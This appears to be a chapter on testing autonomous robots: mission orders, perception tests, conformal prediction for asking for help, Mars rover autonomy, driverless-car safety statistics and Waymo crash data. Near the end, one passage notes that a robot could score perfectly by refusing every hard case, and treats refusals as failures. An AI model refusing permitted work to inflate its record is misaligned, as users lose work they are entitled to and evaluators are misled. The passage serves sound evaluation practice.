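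Orders in the same style might require the patrol robot to always stay inside the property line, keep three metres from any person, and know its own position to within a metre.

| Order | If achieved | If failed | If a constraint is about to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Photograph the north fence | Go to 2 | Go to 2 | Go to 4 |
| 2. Photograph the south fence | Go to 3 | Go to 3 | Go to 4 |
| 3. Revisit every spot that has changed since last night | Go to 4 | Go to 4 | Go to 4 |
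| 4. Return to the dock and send the report | End | Stop and call the guard | Stop and call the guard |

These orders allow 45 sequences of reports. A guard could go through all of them in an afternoon, playing the robot's part by answering "achieved", "failed" or "constraint" at each order. The guard would probably find a mistake in the table. If the robot loses track of its position, the third constraint sends it to order 4, but it can't return to the dock without knowing where it is. It should stop and call the guard instead.

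At the Naval Postgraduate School, a mission specialist, who need not be a programmer, tests and approves the orders. Robot specialists then use the approved version to produce the robot's own orders. Brutzman and colleagues argue that the mission specialist can then reasonably accept legal accountability for errors in the orders. They also rehearse missions in simulation before trying them at sea.

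During the mission, the middle level checks the constraints against its model of the surroundings. If a constraint is at risk, the robot abandons the mission and returns to base or refers the decision to a commander. In an example from Brutzman and colleagues, an enemy submarine escapes into a protected marine reserve, and the robot would not decide by itself whether to follow.

Writing orders this way makes it harder for a robot to satisfy an instruction while missing its point, because a person has specified the steps and considered where each one leads. It also removes some of the freedom that made a general goal attractive. Someone had to work out four orders to replace the guard's single sentence.

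The exhaustive test covers only the top level, which accepts whatever the middle level reports. If the heat sensor misses a person standing behind a post, the robot doesn't apply the three-metre rule, and it drives past or into that person while following its approved orders exactly. Brutzman and colleagues chose a more forgiving setting, noting that there are few civilians underwater and that charts usually show what is on the seabed. On a street, much more depends on the middle level, so its situational awareness needs separate tests.

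### Testing perception, interpretation and prediction

Each of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness requires a different kind of test. For perception, testers compare the robot's detections with a record of what was there, and calculate how often it missed something and how often it reported something that wasn't there. They need both figures because a detector that reported people everywhere would have no misses but many false alarms.

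An overall rate can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose crouching figures make up 5 per cent of the people in the patrol robot's test images. If the software misses one in five of them, those misses add only one percentage point to its overall miss rate, although crouching figures are what a night patrol is looking for. Testers should therefore report separate rates for different distances, lighting, weather and postures. They should count whole encounters as well as single images. Ten images a second don't provide ten independent chances to detect someone, because a detector that misses a person in one image will often miss the same person in the next.

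Interpretation is harder to score because the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, tried to measure it on a wheeled Jackal robot in a mock disaster site. Their software gives each scene four scores between 0 and 1, for noise in the laser sensor, risk to the robot, signs of human activity, and radiation. The risk score starts from the hazard signs the robot detects:

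risk = H<sub>1</sub>/d<sub>1</sub>² + H<sub>2</sub>/d<sub>2</sub>² + …

Here H is the danger level of each sign and d is its distance, so a sign for explosives two metres away counts four times as much as the same sign at four metres. The software scores human activity by looking for belongings. A watch or a set of keys counts for more than a laptop because people are more likely to have one on them. The score also rises when the objects are at similar distances from the robot. The software then combines the four scores into a single figure that an expert operator can use to judge when a scene deserves attention.

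Ruan and colleagues found that the scores changed as the scenes changed, so the measure is sensitive, but a high score need not mean real danger. They set the danger levels and other parameters by judgement because they knew of no dataset that covered all four subjects. An unlabelled drum of solvent would add nothing to the risk score. A stricter test would compare the robot's scores with grades that experienced rescuers independently gave the same scenes.

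To test prediction, researchers can record people moving about, give the software the first part of each recording, and measure how far its forecast is from each person's real position a few seconds later. The average error is misleading here too, and the largest errors are more informative. Most people keep walking in the same direction, so software that always predicts a straight line may have a small average error and still fail when someone turns into the robot's path.

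How much prediction helps a robot depends on the task. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one skill at a time from a robot's software. Task success fell by 9.3 per cent without the skill of understanding actions, but by only 1.9 per cent without the skill of describing the future situation. Prediction could easily matter more than understanding actions for a robot crossing a busy pavement.

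### Vision-language-action models in unfamiliar settings

A robot may do well on all these tests and still struggle when its surroundings change. Huang and colleagues tested this on real hardware. They put a robot arm and two cameras in a photographer's light box, a set-up that costs about $1,050. They recorded 50 human demonstrations of each of ten tasks and trained each of seven models on all 500. Each model then attempted all ten tasks in arrangements similar to the training examples, and eight of the tasks in changed versions, with five runs per task.

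The best performer was π0.5, a 2025 vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. It succeeded in 54 per cent of runs on the ten familiar tasks and 35 per cent on the eight changed ones. Two of the familiar tasks had no changed version, so a fairer comparison uses only the other eight:

| Task | Familiar version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Put bread on a plate | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
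| Put a bowl on a coaster | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Stack one block on another | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Put all the blocks in a box | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Fold a towel | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Shake pepper a set number of times | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Lift a bowl a set number of times | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Press a button a set number of times | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All eight tasks | 22 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

Five runs are too few to draw conclusions about any single row. The overall result is more reliable, partly because someone with no experience of the experiment built a second copy of it elsewhere and got similar success rates on the tasks that Huang and colleagues repeated. The changes were also much milder than the variation in a real kitchen. A plate or towel had a new colour, or the instruction called for a different number of repetitions, but the lighting and camera positions stayed the same.

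For unsupervised work, the counting failures are more worrying than the dropped blocks, because a robot that can't keep track of what it has done can't tell whether the job is finished. It won't report a problem either, because it behaves the same way on the tenth shake as on the first. A new towel colour, by contrast, made little difference to π0.5.

Other experiments found similar losses and some ways to reduce them. *World Pilot* (2026) compared four models on real tasks such as folding towels and fitting lids, with 20 trials per setting. Under unfamiliar conditions, the success rates of three models fell by 25–50 percentage points. The fourth, which also used predictions of how the scene would develop, lost at most 20 points. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), a basic model had a 10 per cent success rate after substitutions such as swapping a pumpkin for a tomato. Adding a method for recovering from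 failures raised the rate to 53 per cent. *Failing Forward* (2026) improved π0.5 by adding corrected failures to its training, which raised success with unseen objects or clutter from 11–16 per cent to 41–55 per cent. A further system, which also used what it had learned from failures to guide its actions, reached 48–64 per cent.

Engineers can therefore reduce the problem of unfamiliar conditions, but even the best of these robots failed in about a third of attempts on the hardest tasks. An owner could leave such a robot alone only if it could tell which attempts were likely to fail and ask for help with those.

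### A guaranteed error rate for asking

The simplest way to decide when a robot should ask for help is to have it ask whenever its software's confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80 per cent. But language models often give wrong answers with high confidence, so answers rated at 80 per cent may be correct much less often than that.

In 2023, Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind addressed this with a system called KnowNo, and much of the later work on the problem builds on it. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each of the five. Because these confidences may be inaccurate, KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that estimates from past examples how low the confidence in the correct option tends to fall.

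The owner first collects N example situations and labels the correct action in each. If f(x, y) is the model's confidence in action y in situation x, each example receives a score that is high when the model had little confidence in the right answer:

κ<sub>i</sub> = 1 − f(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)

The owner then chooses a tolerable error rate ε. The method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the robot keeps every option that satisfies

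f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q

The options that remain form the prediction set, which contains the correct action in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new situations. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose a kitchen robot's owner labels the right action in nine situations, and the model's confidence in those actions is 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20. Each score is one minus the confidence, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.80. The owner accepts one error in ten, so the method ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (9 + 1) × 0.9 = 9, which is 0.80. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.20.

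Someone now asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave. The model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl, and 0.10 to all other options combined. Both bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given that option 0.92, the robot would have gone ahead.

The choice of ε affects both whether the robot asks for help and how many examples the owner needs. An owner who accepts one error in five uses the eighth score, 0.55, which gives a threshold of 0.45. Only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot acts without asking. To limit errors to at most one in twenty, the owner would need a tenth score, but there are only nine examples. That limit requires at least 19.

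The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has a nine in ten chance of being no higher than the largest of the nine. This chance is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set could do worse. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter setting so that the guarantee would hold with 99 per cent confidence for the set they had. Labelling took between an hour and a half and four hours. For tasks with several decisions, they scored each example by its least confident step so that the guarantee would cover the whole task.

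In simulated tests with a target of 85 per cent, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the alternatives, and across the experiments it needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help. But the target counts tasks completed with that help. In the office kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67 per cent of trials. A second robot, which sorted toy food over several steps, asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. Although both robots could meet their targets, they could not have worked for long without someone available to help.

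KnowNo can always meet its target for correct plans by asking for help more often. Ren and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5, an older language model that tended to favour the last two options on the list. The system still reached its target, but the share of cases in which it asked for help rose to 86 per cent. An owner should therefore look at the error rate and the rate of questions together.

### From choosing a plan to carrying it out

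KnowNo relies on three assumptions besides the ranking argument: the text given to the language model describes the relevant objects correctly, the person answers truthfully, and the robot can carry out whatever action it selects. The gap between 87 and 76 per cent in the kitchen shows that the third did not always hold.

Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *INSIGHT* (2025) lists extensions of KnowNo that add measures of whether an action is feasible, plan for several robots, or use images to detect failures. It also points out that KnowNo doesn't apply directly to vision-language-action models. These models produce movements, so there is no short list of written options to choose from.

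*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that generates ten possible movement sequences. A second network predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the right hole". Conformal prediction then narrows down a list of the distinct outcomes plus "none of the above". If one outcome remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take over the controls, because this result indicates that it can't do the task.

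One instruction in the experiment was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". When all ten sequences led to the right-hand hole, the vision-language model given a simple query strongly favoured that hole and did not account for left-handed users. Yuan and colleagues reduced this error by making the model list what the user might mean before judging the outcomes.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85 per cent, and tested it on 40 more. They also measured the share of each run that needed human intervention, counting a question as a single step. When the task was to place a cup in one of two bins, their system's rate was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. In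 the block task, the first two methods were almost equal, at 0.05 and 0.06. The reduction in interventions was small, but the person had to watch every run, while Yuan and colleagues' robot called for help when it needed it.

Their guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would do. If the second network wrongly predicts that the block will go in, the robot may be confident about an outcome that never happens. Other researchers therefore monitor the robot while it is moving. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a detector that uses a vision-language-action model's internal signals to estimate whether the attempt is failing. It sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tested failure detection on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per task, including unfamiliar starting layouts. The robot could complete the task from every layout, so standing still was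 never the right response.

An alarm needs two guarantees. A limit on false alarms alone is easy to satisfy with an alarm that never sounds. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore set their threshold so that it limits false alarms and also ensures that the alarm catches a minimum share of failures before they happen. From the two rates, an owner can work out what an alarm means:

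share of alarms that are real ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Here π is the share of attempts that fail, β the minimum share of failures that the alarm catches, and α the maximum share of successful attempts that set it off. If a robot fails in 10 per cent of attempts, and the alarm catches 80 per cent of failures but also sounds in 20 per cent of successes, only about 31 per cent of alarms are real. A person who receives about two false alarms for every real one may soon stop taking them seriously.

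### When deployment differs from calibration

The main weakness of all these guarantees is that they hold only if new situations come from the same source as the calibration examples. Suppose the kitchen robot moves to a school canteen full of steel containers, which the robot has rarely encountered. If the model's confidence in the right action now falls below the unchanged threshold of 0.20 in 30 per cent of situations, the robot will exclude the right action in all of them. The owner's records will still give the guaranteed error rate as 10 per cent.

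Podolinsky and colleagues measured how much this matters for failure alarms. They repeated their experiment 14 times in simulation, each time excluding some tasks from both training and calibration. One conventional conformal method met its target for false alarms in 57 to 71 per cent of runs on familiar tasks, depending on the target. On unfamiliar tasks, the conventional methods met it in at most 21 per cent. The new method produced no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, because the data couldn't support the rates requested. This is still useful, since the owner learns before deployment that the alarm is not good enough. In the runs where it did produce a threshold, the new method met its target every time on familiar tasks and 40 to 86 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones.

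These percentages come from few runs, and Podolinsky and colleagues treat them as trends. Their measure of early detection gives more cause for caution, because it shows that alarms of this kind lose much of their value on unfamiliar tasks, where an absent owner most needs them. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that raises alarms at random scores at most 20. In simulation, the new detector scored 68 on familiar tasks but 39 on tasks that required an entirely new skill. A simpler method, which checks whether the network's internal signals are closer to those of past failures or past successes, fell from 71 to 16. On a real robot with an unfamiliar task, the new detector scored 26, only a little better than chance.

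Situations can come to differ from the calibration examples even if the robot stays in one place. Its earlier actions affect what it meets next, which is one reason *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) considers the assumption less plausible for tasks with many steps. KnowNo's scoring of whole sequences deals with this only if the new sequences resemble the calibrated ones. An army faces a harder problem, because an opponent who wants the supply truck to fail will look for situations that its calibration did not include.

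Researchers are developing versions that tolerate some change. *When Environments Shift* (2026), for example, presents one for planning. Such methods generally have to assume a limit on how large the change can be, and someone has to justify that limit for the place where the robot will work.

As with testing, the most dependable precaution is to keep the robot's operating limits within the conditions in which its owner collected the calibration examples. If the patrol robot's examples all come from dry summer nights, it should work unwatched only on dry summer nights. When the first snow falls, the guard should go back to watching it and start labelling new examples. The guard should decide this from the weather forecast, because the robot may not detect the change.

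## Measuring whether it does better than an automatic system

A robot may understand its goal and ask for help at the right moments but still do the job no better than an automatic machine that follows a painted line. To find out whether the robot does better, an owner has to give both machines the same job and score them the same way. The result depends on what the owner compares the robot with, which situations the test includes, and whether the test is long enough to show rare failures.

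### Three baselines

Comparing the robot with an automatic system shows whether the task needs autonomy. Comparing the robot with and without human supervision shows what the owner loses by removing the supervisor, and comparing it with a person doing the job shows whether a machine should do the job at all. A robot can easily do well in one of these comparisons and poorly in another.

In an invented example, testers cut the depot's fence in 100 places over several weeks. The line-following robot finds 40 of the cuts. The autonomous patrol robot finds 80 on its own and 92 when a guard watches its video. A guard on foot finds 85. The autonomous robot finds twice as many cuts as the line-follower, but it misses 20 on its own, compared with 8 when a guard is watching.

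The right baseline is whatever would happen if the owner did not leave the robot to work alone. If the guard already sleeps while a line-following robot does its rounds, the autonomous robot is a large improvement. If the autonomous robot would replace a guard who walks the fence, it makes the depot slightly less safe. A manufacturer has a reason to quote the weakest baseline, so a buyer should ask how the robot compares with each one.

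A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a rover on Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so nobody can watch the rover and step in. NASA can still compare an autonomous function with an automatic one, or with people who study the rover's pictures and send instructions for the next day. This makes rovers unusually good evidence on whether autonomous systems do better than automatic ones.

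### Choosing rocks on Mars

NASA's Curiosity rover carries an instrument called ChemCam, which fires a laser at a rock up to 7 metres away and measures the rock's chemistry from the resulting flash of light. The spot it measures is usually less than a millimetre across, so accurate aim is important.

After a drive, the rover often has hours of daylight and power left, but the scientists on Earth have not yet seen its new surroundings. Their only options used to be leaving the laser idle or firing it without a chosen target, which engineers call blind targeting. Blind targeting is automatic because the rover fires the same way whether it faces bedrock or sand.

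Since May 2016 Curiosity has also been able to pick targets with software called AEGIS. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) explains how it works. The software takes a picture, finds sharp edges and joins them into closed outlines. It measures each outlined object's brightness, shape and distance. It discards objects that are too small, out of range, or dangerously close to the rover or the sun, and ranks the rest by how well they match a profile the scientists have set. Finally, it aims the laser at the best match and fires.

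*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) tested AEGIS's choices of target over 2.5 kilometres of driving into unexplored terrain. AEGIS selected the most desired material more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 24 per cent or so without intelligent targeting. The second figure is an estimate of what blind shots would have hit, not a measurement. But even if the estimate was badly wrong and blind shots would have hit the right material half the time, AEGIS would still have done almost twice as well.

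AEGIS kept its advantage over blind targeting, though its success rate fell slightly. JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rovers, reports that over the first four years AEGIS chose the preferred material more than 86 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for blind targeting. Even on the easier test of hitting any rock or outcrop, blind targeting succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time, against more than 90 per cent for AEGIS.

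By this measure, AEGIS can at best match human scientists, because they wrote the profile. Its advantage is that it can choose targets when they can't. Francis and Estlin note that without AEGIS, the rover would not have measured any of the 130 or more targets the system had chosen by March 2018, because the team had no pictures to choose from. After AEGIS came into use, ChemCam's average rate rose from 255 laser shots per Martian day, or sol, to 311, an increase of 22 per cent, though other changes in the mission may have contributed.

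AEGIS does better than people at one narrow task, correcting small errors in the instrument's aim. Commands from Earth can leave the aim off by about 2 thousandths of a radian, or a centimetre at a distance of 5 metres, and many of the mineral veins that interest the scientists are less than half a centimetre wide. In a second mode, AEGIS takes a close-up picture of a target that people have chosen and corrects the aim. Francis and Estlin report that it improved the aim in every run up to March 2018.

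The 93 per cent figure measures only agreement with a profile. If AEGIS picks a strange rock outside the profile, the choice counts as a miss, and if it passes the rock over, the score does not change. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises a similar point about PIXL, an instrument on the newer Perseverance rover that spends longer on spots its software selects. Those longer measurements do not test the spots the software left out. A simple remedy would be to aim a fixed share of shots at random and check whether they find anything the profile excludes. Even so, one of AEGIS's targets gave a surprising result, the highest chlorine concentration that ChemCam had measured up to then.

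NASA's engineers also tested their system before letting it act on its own. They installed AEGIS, software that selects targets for the rover's laser, on Curiosity in October 2015 and spent months checking it. They first let it process pictures, then select targets, and finally fire the laser. By May 2026, AEGIS had chosen 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance.

### Driving on Mars

Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has driving modes that closely match the machines at the depot fence. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists how far the rover had driven in each mode by December 2025.

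| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of driving | Metres per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 9.9 km | 23% | 82 |
| Guarded | Follows the path, but stops if something is in the way | 0.3 km | 1% | 91 |
| Hazard-avoiding | Steers round hazards it detects and zones that people have marked | 31.9 km | 75% | 93 |

The first two modes are automatic, and the guarded one behaves much like the line-follower that stops at a fallen tree. The third is autonomous, and it was about 12 per cent faster than the unguarded mode. On earlier rovers, autonomous driving could be four to ten times slower than following a script, because the rover kept stopping to compute. The 12 per cent difference is weak evidence that autonomy made the rover faster, however, because people choose the mode and have had to plan the path themselves on some of the worst ground,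 which would slow any rover down.

*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known results. In the rover's first Martian year, its navigation software, AutoNav, evaluated 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres it travelled. The previous record for distance evaluated by a rover's own software was 2.4 kilometres, which Opportunity took 14 years to reach. Perseverance also drove 699.9 metres without a person reviewing its progress. The evaluated distance can include stretches where the software mapped the ground but people had already chosen the path, which probably explains why engineers often put the rover's autonomous driving at 90 per cent when the table gives 75.

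These figures measure how much NASA uses autonomy, but heavy use does not prove a benefit. Travel times are better evidence. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) describes a month in 2022 when the rover had to reach an ancient river delta as fast as possible. Perseverance covered 5 kilometres in 31 sols, with AutoNav planning 94.8 per cent of the distance. Opportunity's fastest 5 kilometres took 96 sols, while Curiosity needed 240 and Spirit 594.

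Not all of that was due to autonomy. The team cut back its scientific work, shortened its planning day and chose a route around a field of sand ripples. The rover also had faster computers than its predecessors, which were stopping to do science. Rankin and colleagues ranked AutoNav's ability to drive for several sols on one plan as the largest gain in driving time, ahead of the cut in science. They ran the campaign, so their judgement is informed, but nobody tested it by repeating the journey with AutoNav switched off.

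The 699.9-metre drive is more convincing because a script could not have done it. Over three sols, planners on Earth kept adding new stretches to the route without knowing where the rover had stopped the day before. It might have been at the goal, at the start, or well off the path after avoiding a rock. A scripted drive needs a known starting point, so the planners would have had to wait for data if the rover had been automatic.

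In 2023 the Perseverance rover crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, driving 759 metres to cover a straight-line distance of 520 metres. Much of the extra distance came from steering round rocks that did not appear in the orbital pictures, so a path drawn from those pictures would have run into them. The crossing took six driving sols. Tyler Del Sesto, one of the rover's planners, estimated in JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) that Curiosity would have taken about 12 sols longer.

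### Where rover autonomy stands in 2026

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance's total driving distance reached 45.22 kilometres, breaking Opportunity's record for driving on another world. Perseverance took five and a half years, compared with nearly 15 for Opportunity, according to Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance*.

Perseverance drives very slowly compared with people on the spot. The Apollo 17 astronauts drove 35.74 kilometres on the Moon in three days in 1972, a distance that took the rover about four years. Little of that gap comes from poor decisions. Closing it would require changing the motors, because engineers geared the wheels for climbing, which limits the rover to about 4 centimetres a second. Rankin and colleagues report that sensing and computing no longer limit its speed.

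The rover can now drive itself in more conditions than it could in 2023. For two months in 2024 it could not use AutoNav because the ground was too rocky or sloped more than the 16 degrees its settings allowed. Engineers had chosen that limit cautiously, and it had suited the flat crater floor for three years. They have since raised it and changed the software. In February 2026 the rover also worked out its own position by matching its pictures to an orbital map. Previously, the uncertainty in its position grew as it drove, until people had to correct it. In 2022, for example, it stopped in front of a gap between two craters because its position had become too uncertain to ensure that it would avoid the zones planners had marked around them.

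*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) concludes that rovers can mostly automate normal driving but still need people to help them recover from hazards such as sand traps, which their onboard software can't handle. When Opportunity sank into a sand ripple in 2005, engineers needed 39 sols to get it out. Robot arms are also less autonomous than wheels. For example, engineers on Earth check beforehand whether Perseverance's arm will hit anything.

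People have also planned the overall route. They mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and AutoNav finds its way between them. Perseverance first drove routes planned by an AI model on 8 and 10 December 2025, covering 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how engineers gave Anthropic's Claude the orbital pictures and slope data that human planners use. The model identified bedrock, boulders and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

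Before sending both plans, engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, which tracked more than 500,000 variables, and made small changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed sand ripples more clearly than Claude's orbital pictures, so the planners divided the route more finely there. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate the method would halve planning time.

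The drives are therefore evidence about planners' workload when people still approve each plan, but they don't show how the model would perform without human checks. There were only two drives, and nobody planned another route over the same ground for comparison. If the model does halve planning time, that would still matter to a mission whose robotics team lost over half its members in little more than a year.

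### Failures too rare to see in a test

Missed rocks are common enough to count, but serious failures may be too rare. Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out, but NASA has operated only a handful of rovers, so we can't infer much from one loss about the risk to the next rover. Driverless cars have traveled much farther, which makes them a better example for examining how much a record without serious failures proves.

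Let p be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, and suppose a fleet drives n miles without one. If the miles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pn</sup>

A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence rejects any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies e<sup>−pn</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives pn = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so

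p ≤ 3/n

After 300 miles without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than one per 100 miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The research organisation RAND applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To show that a driverless fleet does no worse, n has to be at least

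3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites the same RAND figure. Injuries are much easier to study. RAND put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

One death during the test changes the sum. The tester then has to solve e<sup>−m</sup>(1 + m) = 0.05, where m is the expected number of deaths, and the answer is about 4.74 instead of 3. The fleet would need some 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are better than people takes longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 per cent improvement. That follows from requiring the difference between the two rates to exceed 1.645 standard errors:

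n ≈ 1.645² × 0.8 / (0.2² × 0.0000000109) ≈ 5 billion miles

Even then, a fleet that really was 20 per cent safer would fail about half the time, because its record would fall short of the threshold by chance.

Those distances seemed out of reach in 2016, but by June 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Reaching 275 million would not be enough by itself, because the calculation also requires that nobody has died and that every mile is equally relevant. Waymo has changed its software, vehicles and cities over that period, so an early mile in sunny Phoenix is weaker evidence about this winter's software in a new city than the calculation assumes.

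An objection from the other side is that the formula treats a car's mileage as the only thing anyone knows about it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had reworked RAND's problem with colleagues replies that nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. Clean miles add to that confidence. This seems right, but it makes the case for safety depend more on the earlier evidence, which is often harder for an outsider to check than mileage. The researcher still thinks the simple calculation is useful for exposing claims that go far beyond the evidence.

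### Waymo against human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. It sorts crashes into eleven types and compares the rate of each with a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. According to a summary on the website Human Progress, Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists.

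Sorting crashes by type makes the study more useful than a single rate would, but the study covers too few miles to show much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Even if Waymo's crashes had killed no one, the rule of three would only show that its death rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles, almost five times the human rate.

Waymo produced this study and earlier ones like it, so outside confirmation is useful. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes overall than human drivers, according to TechSpot, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent below in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent below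 in San Francisco. Differences in which crashes count as reportable to the police may explain part of this variation. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, though it was still testing there and had driven few miles.

Most of the criticism concerns the human baseline. The average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA called it far too low a bar. An attentive driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking would be a higher one. Differences in reporting bias the comparison the other way. Companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes, but people don't report every minor collision to the police, so human drivers look safer than they are.

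*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects to comparing cars working in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. If human drivers have many of their crashes on icy rural roads at night, an automated taxi that never drives in those conditions will beat the average without driving any better. The paper also argues that a good net rate can hide risk that has moved from one group of people to another, or driving that any court would call negligent in a person.

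None of this overturns the main finding. Reporting differences alone could not plausibly explain an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, and an independent body found the reduction. However, the finding compares autonomous cars with human drivers and does not test them against an automatic system. That hardly matters for a taxi in city traffic, because no automatic car could do the job. It matters a great deal for a depot or a mine, where a vehicle on a fixed track might do just as well. Crash rates also leave out trips on which a car stops safely and then needs a person to get it moving.

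### Measuring whether it covers the whole task

Waymo's average hid its weaker results in San Francisco and Austin, and Perseverance is a more extreme case. The rover measures its own movement by tracking features of the ground from one picture to the next. This has worked 99.83 per cent of the time over the whole mission. In late 2024, however, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground with no features to track, and the method failed 34 times. That stretch was less than 0.2 per cent of the distance driven by December 2025 but accounted for 42 per cent of the failures, a rate per metre more than 200 times the average. The planners got the rover across by relaxing the checks, since the soil was firm and the rover could free itself even after spinning its wheels for 20 metres.

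To measure comprehensiveness, testers first need a list of the situations that the task presents. They can start with logs, accident records and the people who do the job now. The list will never be complete, but testers can estimate how much is missing with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for codebreaking. They count the kinds of situation that have occurred exactly once, and divide by the number of trips. If 12 kinds of situation occurred exactly once in 1,000 logged trips, roughly 1.2 per cent of future trips will involve a situation that is not on the list.

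Each situation then gets a weight. If f is the share of trips on which it occurs, q the share of those on which the system fails, and h the harm that a failure does, then

failure rate = f<sub>1</sub>q<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>q<sub>2</sub> + …

expected harm = f<sub>1</sub>q<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>q<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + …

Testers should count a refusal as a failure to deliver. Otherwise a robot can get a perfect score by refusing every hard case. Similarly, AutoNav's record would look better if it left out the two months when nobody could use the system.

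In an invented example, the army's supply truck has an automatic and an autonomous version, and each makes 1,000 trips. The automatic version follows a stored path and stops for anything in front of it, while the autonomous version steers round obstacles. A failure means a late delivery, unless someone is lying in the road, in which case it means the truck hits them.

| Situation | Trips | Failures, automatic truck | Failures, autonomous truck |
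|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 700 | 7 | 7 |
| Object blocking the road | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Thick dust | 90 | 45 | 18 |
| Person lying in the road | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| All trips | 1,000 | 252 | 46 |

The autonomous truck fails in 4.6 per cent of cases, compared with 25.2 per cent for the automatic truck. However, it mistook a person on the ground for debris, tried to squeeze past and ran them over. It fails in one in ten cases of this class, in which the automatic truck never fails.

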